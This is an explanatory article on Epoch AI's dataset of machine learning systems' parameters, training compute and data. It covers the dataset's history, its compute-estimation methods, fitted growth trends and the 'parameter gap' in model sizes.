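# Epoch's Parameter, Compute and Data Trends dataset, 2021–2023

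## How the dataset began and how its entries were made

*Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* is a public table of machine learning systems. The 2021 to 2023 version runs from the early 1950s to the large language models of the time. Each row gives one system's date, its size and, where these could be determined, the amounts of computation and data used to train it. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón began the table in 2021, and the research group Epoch, now Epoch AI, later took it over. Its *Epoch Database Guide* lists Our World in Data and The Economist among the outlets that have used the table's figures.

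The contributors had to estimate many of those figures because developers' papers often omitted the details needed to calculate how much computation a model had used.

### Three inputs to a model

A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is its number of parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Training dataset size is the number of distinct data points the model learned from, counted in words for text and images for vision.

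These quantities vary so much that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, nearly six orders of magnitude more. Researchers can also express steady growth as a doubling time. Doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so a quantity that grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year doubles every year, and one that grows by 0.6 doubles every six months.

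The case for recording all three inputs came from research on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute. With plenty of data, the loss was (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant, so doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by about 0.95. The exponents for data and compute were 0.095 and 0.050. But each law held only while the other two inputs were not the bottleneck. For example, a model eight times larger needed roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty.

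A forecaster who followed model size alone could be badly wrong. The clearest case came nine months after the table first appeared. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, Jurassic at 178 billion and Gopher at 280 billion, all trained on about 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The paper estimates that Gopher's compute would have produced a better model if it had been used to train one a quarter of the size on four times as much text.

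### From parameter counts to compute

In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a post with the dates and parameter counts of 139 systems. As far as they knew, it was the biggest public dataset of its kind. They hoped it would help separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger models.

They started with parameters partly because Kaplan and colleagues had shown that model size mattered, and partly because parameter counts were easy to get. Papers usually stated the number or described the architecture well enough for a reader to derive it. Even then, they wrote that compute and dataset size were arguably more important, and that parameter counts were hard to compare across designs. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each input through only some of its parts, so it can have many parameters while using very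 little compute per input.

The project was small. Sevilla had a Marie Curie research grant, and the authors thanked the Spanish branch of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, for "creating a space to incubate projects such as this one". Girish Sastry, who had co-written OpenAI's survey of the compute behind older AI systems, advised them at the start. The authors offered $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to $600 in all. Sevilla also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asking for volunteers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in a spreadsheet.

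Others joined the project, and by February 2022 the dataset's recommended citation had nine names. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gave training compute for 123 "milestone" systems. With permission, they had added parts of three other collections: Akronomicon, a leaderboard of large models; AI Tracker, which followed what models could do; and Computer Progress, which matched benchmark results to compute. They left the analysis of training data for later work.

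### Which systems got in

The June 2021 post describes its test of notability as subjective. More than 1,000 citations counted in a paper's favor, as did a paper-of-the-year award or frequent citation as a seminal work. When a paper described one model at several sizes, the compilers usually entered the main version or the largest.

By 2022 the rules were more explicit. According to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of the compute paper, a milestone system needed major historical influence, a significant improvement on the state of the art, over 1,000 citations, or deployment in an important setting. The paper describing the system also had to report experiments, have a key machine learning component and aim to push the state of the art. If two papers described the same system, the dataset included only the more influential one. Because citations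 take years to accumulate, Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward.

The June 2021 post lists several biases in the dataset. It contained more academic work than commercial work, because companies disclose less. It also contained more recent systems than old ones, more papers in English, and more vision, language and game-playing systems than speech recognition or self-driving ones. Papers with an easily found parameter count were more likely to be included, especially those about models "developed to test the limits of how large a model can be". The compilers also favored systems they found interesting.

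If the table over-represents high-compute systems equally in every decade, the trend line is too high, but its slope and the doubling time are unaffected. Sevilla and colleagues made this argument but noted that the bias is not equal across decades, because obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1960s. A larger table would therefore add low-compute systems mostly in later years, making growth before 2010 look slightly slower.

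The switch to subjective selection around 2020 is more worrying. Older systems were included for their citations, while recent ones were included because they looked important at the time, which favors very large models from famous companies. By itself, this would make the end of the trend line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues expected the opposite net effect, because the largest models seemed to them to be growing more slowly than the rest, so giving those models extra weight would lengthen the estimated doubling time. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the largest models really are a separate, slower-growing group.

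### What counts as a data point

No single unit of dataset size fits every kind of system, so the contributors used several. Under the rules in the database guide, a data point is an image for image classifiers, a word for language models and speech recognizers, a word in the input language for translation, and a timestep for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. An image and a word have little in common, so dataset sizes can be compared within a domain but not between domains.

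Counting words rather than tokens avoids a problem, since models split text into tokens in different ways. In the corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token, and a different tokenizer would give a different ratio. However, when a paper reports only tokens, the count has to be converted to words.

The column gives the number of distinct data points, so images used ninety times in training count once, although all ninety passes count toward the model's compute.

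### Estimating compute by counting operations

The project's two methods for estimating compute come from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues turned them into a guide with worked examples, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, which they posted on January 20, 2022.

The first method is a multiplication:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

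An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A connection carries one artificial neuron's output to another. In the forward pass, when the network turns an input into an output, the computer multiplies the value on each connection by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. The 2 is the number of operations per connection, one multiplication and one addition.

The 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the weights. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone.

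This is a rule of thumb, and in a separate analysis Epoch AI found that the backward pass can take one to three times as much compute as the forward pass. The first layer skips half the work of the backward pass because no layer comes before it. With small batches of examples, updating the weights adds noticeably to the compute. For deep convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the ratio is very close to two when the batches are large.

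In most language models, each parameter serves about one connection per token, so the formula simplifies to roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, with the same factor of 6 that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The shortcut fails for convolutional networks, which reuse each parameter at many positions in an image and so have far more connections than parameters. It also fails for word embeddings, the lookup tables that turn words into lists of numbers, because they hold parameters but perform no arithmetic.

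For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The calculation has no separate factor for epochs because the 300 billion tokens the model processed already include repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports 3.14 × 10^23 operations from the same calculation, using the unrounded size of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need about ten years to perform that many.

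They left out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, reasoning that it typically takes less than 10 percent of the compute in models like these. They also adjusted the multiplier when a model's architecture made it necessary. In Google's T5 models, only half the parameters are active for any given token, so they used 3 instead of 6, which gives 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the 11-billion-parameter version.

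### Estimating compute from hardware

Some papers describe the architecture too vaguely for counting but do name the chips and the training time. The second method uses those:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's advertised top speed that it reaches in practice. It is always below one because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

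AlexNet's developers, for example, trained it for "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Running at peak speed for five and a half days, the two GPUs would perform 1.5 × 10^18 operations. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33 percent utilization, which lowers the estimate to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

The estimate scales with the assumed rate, and the project did not always use the same one. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for everything else in the guide, but said they were unsure which rate was best. Less than a month later, the team said in a footnote to the February 2022 summary that it had often assumed 10 percent.

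| Assumed utilization | Who used or measured it | AlexNet estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Often assumed for the 2022 compute paper | 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 33% | Amodei and Hernandez | 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 40% | January 2022 guide, for networks other than large language models | 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 75% | Top of the range in the project's own tests | 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP |

This can be checked for AlexNet, which trained on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Multiplying these numbers together, then by 2 and by 3, gives 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. (Amodei and Hernandez printed 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from less rounded inputs.) The result fits 33 percent very well and suggests that 10 percent is too low by a factor of three.

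Other evidence points to utilization above 10 percent. Epoch AI directly measured 30 to 75 percent for most architectures, though on single GPUs, where utilization tends to be higher than on large clusters. But the January 2022 guide also cites 25 percent for GPT-3, 39 percent for Google's GShard, and 56.5 percent for LaMDA, a Google language model from early 2022. The 10 percent figure was based mainly on a subjective guess, from a report on AI timelines, about developers who do not "optimize hard".

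A paper may also leave out which chip it used or how the computer stored numbers. If the chip was not named, the guide advised using the average speed of the chips in that year's papers. If the paper did not say whether numbers were stored in 32 bits or in the faster 16-bit format, the guide advised assuming 32 for work before 2019 and 16 for large corporate models. A wrong guess about the format can distort a compute estimate more than a wrong utilization rate. In the guide's table of average chip speeds, the 2018 figure is 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10^14 for 16-bit, nearly twelve times higher. The guide therefore recommended counting operations whenever there was enough information to do so.

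### What the figures leave out

A compute entry covers the final training run, including any pre-training on a larger dataset, but not failed runs or the earlier versions that researchers tried and adjusted. The February 2022 summary explains that developers rarely report compute that did not go directly into the finished model. The guide adds that the final run is what someone would need to reproduce the result. The column is therefore a reasonable measure of the compute needed to train a known design once, but only a lower bound on the compute used to develop it. The gap could differ a lot from one laboratory to another.

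### How accurate the estimates are

The contributors explained each compute estimate in a note on its spreadsheet cell so that anyone could check the reasoning. The database guide later included a sample note, which gave the formula and then the figure or table and page number where each input could be found.

Sevilla and colleagues reported that few people had suggested corrections since the dataset went public. They then wrote that they expected miscalculation "to be a significant source of error", although the context suggests they meant the opposite. The small number of suggestions is weak evidence either way, since checking an entry means reading a technical paper closely for a reward of at most $5.

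Mistakes are easy to make. The guide's first worked example is an invented network that reads sequences of images. The calculation for its convolutional layer uses the dimensions of the image where the guide's own formula calls for the dimensions of the filter. The formula gives 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP for that layer, but the example has 1.024 × 10^12, which makes the final total about 700 times too high. No real system's entry depends on this example, but the notes existed so that people could find mistakes of this kind.

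Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their compute estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. They based this on a comparison in the guide, where they had applied both methods to the few models that allowed it, and the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Amodei and Hernandez had earlier found similar agreement. Their two estimates for the image classifier VGG were 8.5 × 10^18 and 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP. Their published pairs differed by at most a factor of about 1.5, for a system that searched automatically for network designs.

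This comparison is good evidence that the formulas work but weaker evidence that the table as a whole is accurate, because it only includes models whose developers disclosed both the architecture and the hardware. Entries are more doubtful where developers disclosed little, and one that combines a guessed chip with 10 percent utilization could easily be off by more than a factor of two. Amodei and Hernandez claimed less precision for their own figures, aiming to be within a factor of two to three, and OpenAI's later addendum on systems from before 2012 aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

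Random errors of this size have little effect on a trend that covers many orders of magnitude. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for them by adding artificial noise to the data when they calculated their confidence intervals. An error that changes over time would distort the trend more. If real utilization rose over the years while the assumed rate stayed fixed, the hardware-based estimates would be increasingly too low, and growth would look slower than it was. Epoch AI has since become more cautious about single entries. Its current documentation page, *Estimation*, gives even the best-documented entries a 90 percent confidence interval of a factor of three in either direction.

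## What the trend lines for training compute showed

Before the dataset existed, the usual figure for growth in training compute came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Amodei and Hernandez plotted about 15 systems, from AlexNet to DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. The total increase from 2012 to late 2017 was 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law for chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. In a later addendum, OpenAI estimated that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

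Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the fast trend would end soon. Three years later, Lyzhov (2021) argued in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that it had ended around the time they published. Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's plot and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, and Lyzhov expected such a run to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

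Both estimates depend on a few very large runs. AlphaGo Zero, for example, comes near the end of OpenAI's series, which makes that trend steeper, and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison, which makes the later trend flatter.

### Fitting lines to 123 systems

With 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues could estimate growth for milestone models in general as well as for record holders. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute:

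log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

Here b is growth in orders of magnitude per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b.

The researchers first calculated a Z-score for each system, the number of standard deviations by which its log compute was above or below the average for systems published at around the same time. They removed systems with unusually little compute, those scoring below −2, many of which came from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. They then put systems from about 2016 onward with a score above 0.76 in a separate large-scale group. In both cases they picked the outliers by eye and then chose a threshold to select them automatically.

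Epoch used a bootstrap to calculate the confidence intervals. It resampled the systems 1,000 times, and each time it added noise by multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, then refitted the line. The intervals cover the middle 95 percent of the results.

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× (1.3 to 1.6) |
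| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× (2.5 to 6.9) |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× (1.6 to 2.9) |

The doubling time in the first row is close to that of Moore's law, although it rests on 19 systems over 58 years. The second row may have the wrong start date. Its sample size and doubling time match a fit that starts in 2012 elsewhere in the paper, while the fit from 2010 has 77 systems and a doubling time of 5.6 months. The choice of start date makes almost no difference, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs and getting competitive results from deep networks before AlexNet.

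In their February 2022 summary, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. The fitted line for all models rises by a factor of only about 60 million, from 10^15 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. They presumably got the larger number by comparing a small system from 2010 with one of the largest from 2021.

Training compute grew at similar rates in most fields. It doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. The estimate for the 13 game-playing systems was 4.5 months, but it was too uncertain to rule out a decline in compute.

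### One trend or two

The doubling times of 5.7 months from Sevilla and colleagues and 3.4 months from OpenAI mostly describe different periods. When Sevilla and colleagues used only their 31 systems from September 2012 to December 2017, roughly OpenAI's period, they got 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. Their larger dataset therefore reproduced OpenAI's 2018 result. The disagreement was about what had happened after that period and whether a single trend line should describe all the models.

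The period after December 2017 gave a doubling time of 4.5 months. The whole period from 2012 to 2022 gave 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the two shorter lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The first period ends just after DeepMind's large Go systems, which probably pulled up the end of its line. Much of the apparent slowdown is therefore a drop in level between the two fits, and growth was nearly as fast afterwards as before.

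One interpretation is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that a second trend split off in late 2015, when companies began training a few models, starting with AlphaGo, with far more compute than the rest. On that view, Amodei and Hernandez had mixed the two groups, and the jump from ordinary models to very large ones made growth look faster than it was in either group.

Sevilla and colleagues favored two trends over one, mainly because Lyzhov had shown that a single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017 and because spending seemed to have changed abruptly. For spending, they cited rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They also noted that the training compute of regular-scale models had kept growing at about the same rate, doubling every 5.3 months before 2016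 and every 5.9 months after.

That last point is weak evidence, because the doubling time after 2016 is also compatible with no change when the large-scale models are included (6.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 10.0). The Z-score threshold is weak evidence too, because a single trend with ordinary scatter would have produced a large-scale group of about the same size. In a normal distribution, about 22 percent of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, and the large-scale group contained 19 of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, or 24 percent.

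"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" says its authors were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". It lists 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, including OpenAI Five, Megatron-LM and DALL-E. It also tests lower thresholds for classifying a model as large-scale. In this version of the analysis, a threshold of 0.76 gave 20 large-scale models with a doubling time of 10.3 months, 0.6 gave 26 models and 10.7 months, and 0.54 gave 32 models and 11.6 months. The doubling time therefore does not depend much on the threshold, but this does not show that the groups are really separate.

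The best statistical evidence for a separate group is its slower growth, though the growth intervals in the table overlap slightly. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower growth might be noise. If it was real, they suggested the causes might include the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, or large models that companies had not disclosed.

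The two trends could not both have continued indefinitely, because the regular-scale trend was growing faster. In early 2022 the large-scale line was about 40 times higher than the regular-scale one. At the fitted rates, the lines would cross in about 2028, and regular-scale models would then start to use more training compute than large-scale ones.

### Why selection matters more than errors in single entries

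The bootstrap allows for errors in the compute estimates, but not for bias in which systems the contributors included. Multiplying each estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2 would typically change the 9.9-month doubling time by less than a month, even with only 16 large-scale models.

A drift in selection could affect the estimated doubling times far more. Suppose contributors had gradually shifted toward choosing bigger models, so that the typical entry was ten times too large by the end of the period compared with the start. Correcting for that shift would lengthen the regular-scale doubling time from 5.7 months to about 6.6. It would lengthen the large-scale doubling time much more, from 9.9 months to about 17, because that trend covers only about six years.

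A tenfold shift is possible, because models that companies trained in the same year differed in compute by far more than that. Resampling would not reveal such a shift, since every sample comes from the same table. The best check is to collect data on more systems and see whether the slope changes.

### The 2024 re-analysis

*Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, re-estimated the trend using 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It found that compute had grown by 4.1× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6, close to the 2022 result of 4.4× for all models since 2010. This is some evidence that the selection of models had not distorted the earlier result, although the new entries had to meet similar tests of notability. The estimate for models released after February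 2022 alone was 4.4×, but its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8.

Epoch AI also replaced the large-scale category with frontier models, defined as those among the ten with the most training compute at the time of their release. Under the old definition, a model's status depended on the average of its contemporaries, so adding small models to the dataset could turn a medium-sized model into a large-scale one. Small models don't affect the top ten, and one enormous model takes only one place. The new rule is also simpler, and Epoch AI thought it better matched what people mean by the frontier. But the compute needed to enter the top ten can never fall, so the series is poorly suited to showing a decline.

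The training compute of frontier models grew by 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The rate hardly changed whether Epoch AI defined the frontier as the top 5 models, the top 20, or anything in between, but the old large-scale definition gave 3.7× a year on the same data.

Growth in frontier training compute slowed to 4.2× a year after about 2018, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI suggested, though not confidently, that developers could scale up quickly at first because early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available. It thought that beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

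The 4.2× figure leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the program. Epoch AI argued they were unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including both lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3× a year, because they raise the start of the later period. But that figure assumes the trend changed slope without a jump. In Epoch AI's appendix, a model that allows a jump in 2018 fits slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and gives about 4.4×.

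The same two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had also complicated an estimate in 2022. Sevilla and colleagues looked only at models that had set a compute record and found a doubling time of 7.5 months from 2016 on when they excluded the two systems. With them included, the paper reports 8.5 months in its table but about a year in its text.

The re-analysis describes one frontier whose growth slowed, which is closer to the single-trend interpretation that Sevilla and colleagues had rejected. Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but Epoch AI found that growth for the largest ones also slowed, to about 5× a year after mid-2020, when they caught up with the frontier of AI as a whole.

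### Checking the trend against later models

Epoch AI tested its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3 to the two largest models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. The table also includes the same calculation for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Model | Release | Projection at 4× a year | Projection at 5× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
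| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

The first two matches are a weak test because the compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch AI's own estimates, and both models were in the data that produced the growth rates. Epoch AI also calculated growth rates using only data from before GPT-3, which gave 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. These rates imply between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. This is a fairer test, but the range is so wide that GPT-4 was likely to fall within it.

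Grok 4 is a better check because it came out after the analysis. Its estimated compute implies growth of about 4.3× a year since GPT-3. But it is only one model, and its compute figure is also an Epoch AI estimate.

The large-scale trend from the 2022 paper matched later models much worse. Extended at 2.3× a year, it gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at GPT-4's release and 1.4 × 10^25 at Grok 4's. Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' training compute are about 10 and 35 times higher. The largest model will normally be above its group's average, but probably not by that much. Either the slow growth of 2016 to 2022 was partly noise or it ended soon after the paper appeared.

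### Growth up to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6× a year for the same rate.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute for the ten largest models since 2018, which it again measured at 4.2× a year. Chip speed grew by about 1.4× a year, the number of chips by 1.7× and the length of training runs by 1.5×. These rates do not multiply to exactly 4.2× because different models are missing different figures. Utilization rose by about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with utilization figures, so assuming constant utilization would distort the trend only slightly.

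Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, but runs cannot keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI warns that an end to this trend could slow compute growth after 2027, unless developers compensate with more chips. Without longer runs, growth would be roughly 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next step.

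The largest known training run may already have fallen below the trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to that date gives about 2 × 10^27 FLOP at 4× growth a year and 8 × 10^27 at 5×, or 4 and 15 times Grok 4's compute. One slow year would barely change an average taken since 2020, so the 5× figure does not rule out a recent stall.

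A shortage of chips does not seem to be the main reason. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI scaling, developers trained the early 2025 generation of frontier models on about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, possibly using about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest data center on Epoch AI's dashboard now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Companies may have had less reason to use that capacity for one very large run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that they were no longer getting enough benefit from scaling up pretraining, and the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. Companies may also have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate the compute used.

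In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that this included the training after pretraining. A reply to that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since he had said only "most". But 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, a model from the year before, so some of the most capable models of 2026 were well below the compute record.

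## What the records of model size and training data showed

The first findings from the dataset were about model size. In the June 2021 post, which Epoch AI now hosts, the compilers looked for a jump in size around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took off, and found none in any field. They took this as weak support for the view that deep learning was continuing an existing trend when it overtook other methods. Training compute complicates that reading because it started growing much faster around 2010. A network can use far more compute without having more parameters, for example by training on more images.

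The post reports a jump in the size of language models somewhere between 2016 and 2018. From 2000 until then, model size in every field had doubled every 18 to 24 months, by the post's "eyeball estimate". For language models after the jump, the post gives a doubling time of 3 to 5 months in one place and 4 to 8 months in another.

### Fitting lines to model size

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues fitted lines to the logarithm of size for 238 models.

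| Period and group | Models | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all models | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | no identifiable trend | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in log size that the release date accounts for. After 2018 it is less than a third, so the line predicts the size of any particular model poorly. The doubling time is also less certain than the paper's range of 3.5 to 4.3 months suggests. For a line with this much scatter through 129 points, the standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 3.3 to 5.7 months.

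Splitting the recent models into two groups nearly halves the growth rate, partly because the lower group leaves out every very large model. Those models all date from 2020 or later, so excluding them necessarily flattens the group's trend line. The researchers warned that the split risked overfitting.

The 39-month doubling time before 2018 is about twice as long as the 18 to 24 months judged by eye in 2021, mainly because the 2022 fit starts in 1952, while the 2021 estimate starts in 2000. From 1952 to 2018, model size rose from about 10 parameters to about 3 × 10^7. If it doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 on, it must have doubled every four to five years before that, and a single line through both periods averages the two rates. The early part of the line is also based on few systems. About 80 percent of the 238 models date from after 2010, and Villalobos and colleagues thought the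 data was reliable only for the last decade.

Growth in model size sped up later than growth in compute. The researchers suggested that interest had shifted to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

The fast growth in model size did not last. Four more years at 0.9 orders of magnitude a year would have made models about 4,000 times larger. PaLM, a Google language model from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters. The largest base model compared in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about three times as many as PaLM. Some closed models may be larger, but they are very unlikely to be a thousand times larger.

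### The parameter gap

Almost no models fell between the two groups in the table, in the range from 20 to 70 billion parameters. The researcher Derek Jones noticed this "parameter gap" in 2021. Villalobos and colleagues tested whether it could be due to chance. They assumed that model size follows one exponential trend with random scatter, fitted the trend and the scatter to the real data, and generated 10,000 artificial histories, each with 238 models on the same dates as the real ones. In each history they measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models.

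"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" puts the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 10^-5. That figure must come from extrapolating the tail of the distribution, because 10,000 simulated histories cannot directly show a frequency below one in 10,000. The estimate also assumes a single growth trend, but the paper's own fits show that growth changed in 2018. Because that assumption is wrong, the low probability does not by itself show that something kept developers out of the range.

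The evidence for the gap was much weaker when the researchers repeated the test within single fields. The probability was 0.02 for the 71 language models and 0.23 for the mixed group of other systems. Only 12 of the language models were above the gap, barely enough to count as a group. The dataset also kept only the largest model from each paper, which excluded some models inside the gap, including a 62-billion-parameter PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model.

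Villalobos and colleagues favored two explanations. One was the difficulty of splitting a model's training across machines. A single GPU of the time could hold about 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and a machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could hold about 20 billion. A larger model had to run across several machines, which communicate more slowly and require much more engineering. Since any model above 20 billion parameters needed this extra work, a developer who did it might as well train a much larger one. However, the practitioners who corresponded with the researchers did not name this threshold as a major factor in their decisions.

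The other explanation for the gap was competition with GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text expected to need a model at least as large, and everyone else worked on cheaper models for other tasks. The researchers thought the evidence supported this explanation best, since most models below the gap did not compete with GPT-3 directly. But no gap had followed a similar jump in size in 2013, with the word-embedding model Word2Vec.

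"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" also predicted that the gap would close within a couple of years, and it did. Epoch AI's list of language models includes Meta's LLaMA-65B from February 2023, seven months after the paper, then Falcon-40B from March and Yi-34B from November. LLaMA-65B had just over a third of GPT-3's parameters, but about 3.5 times as much training data and 1.8 times as much compute. By then developers knew from the Chinchilla results that they could compete with GPT-3 by training a smaller model on more text. This fits the competition explanation, although cheaper training across several machines could have had the same effect.

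The gap would be hard to define for many current models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any given token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its total parameter count is far above the gap, but the number it uses per token falls inside it.

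### Growth in training data

The dataset's third column, training dataset size, became more important because developers were training smaller models on more text. In 2022 Epoch's researchers also fitted trends to this column. Language datasets had grown by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.28) across 79 systems, and vision datasets by 0.09 (0.08 to 0.11) across 55. At these rates, language datasets doubled about every 16 months and vision datasets about every 40. Vision datasets grew more slowly partly because researchers kept reusing the same data. About a third of the vision systems from 1998 to 2016 were trained on either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs.

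The 2022 analysis also found that small language datasets had nearly disappeared after 2016, with almost every notable language model using more than 10^8 words. The researchers warned that this might be an artifact of their small sample. It probably was, since Epoch AI's current list has 18 language models from 2017 to 2019 that used two million words or fewer.

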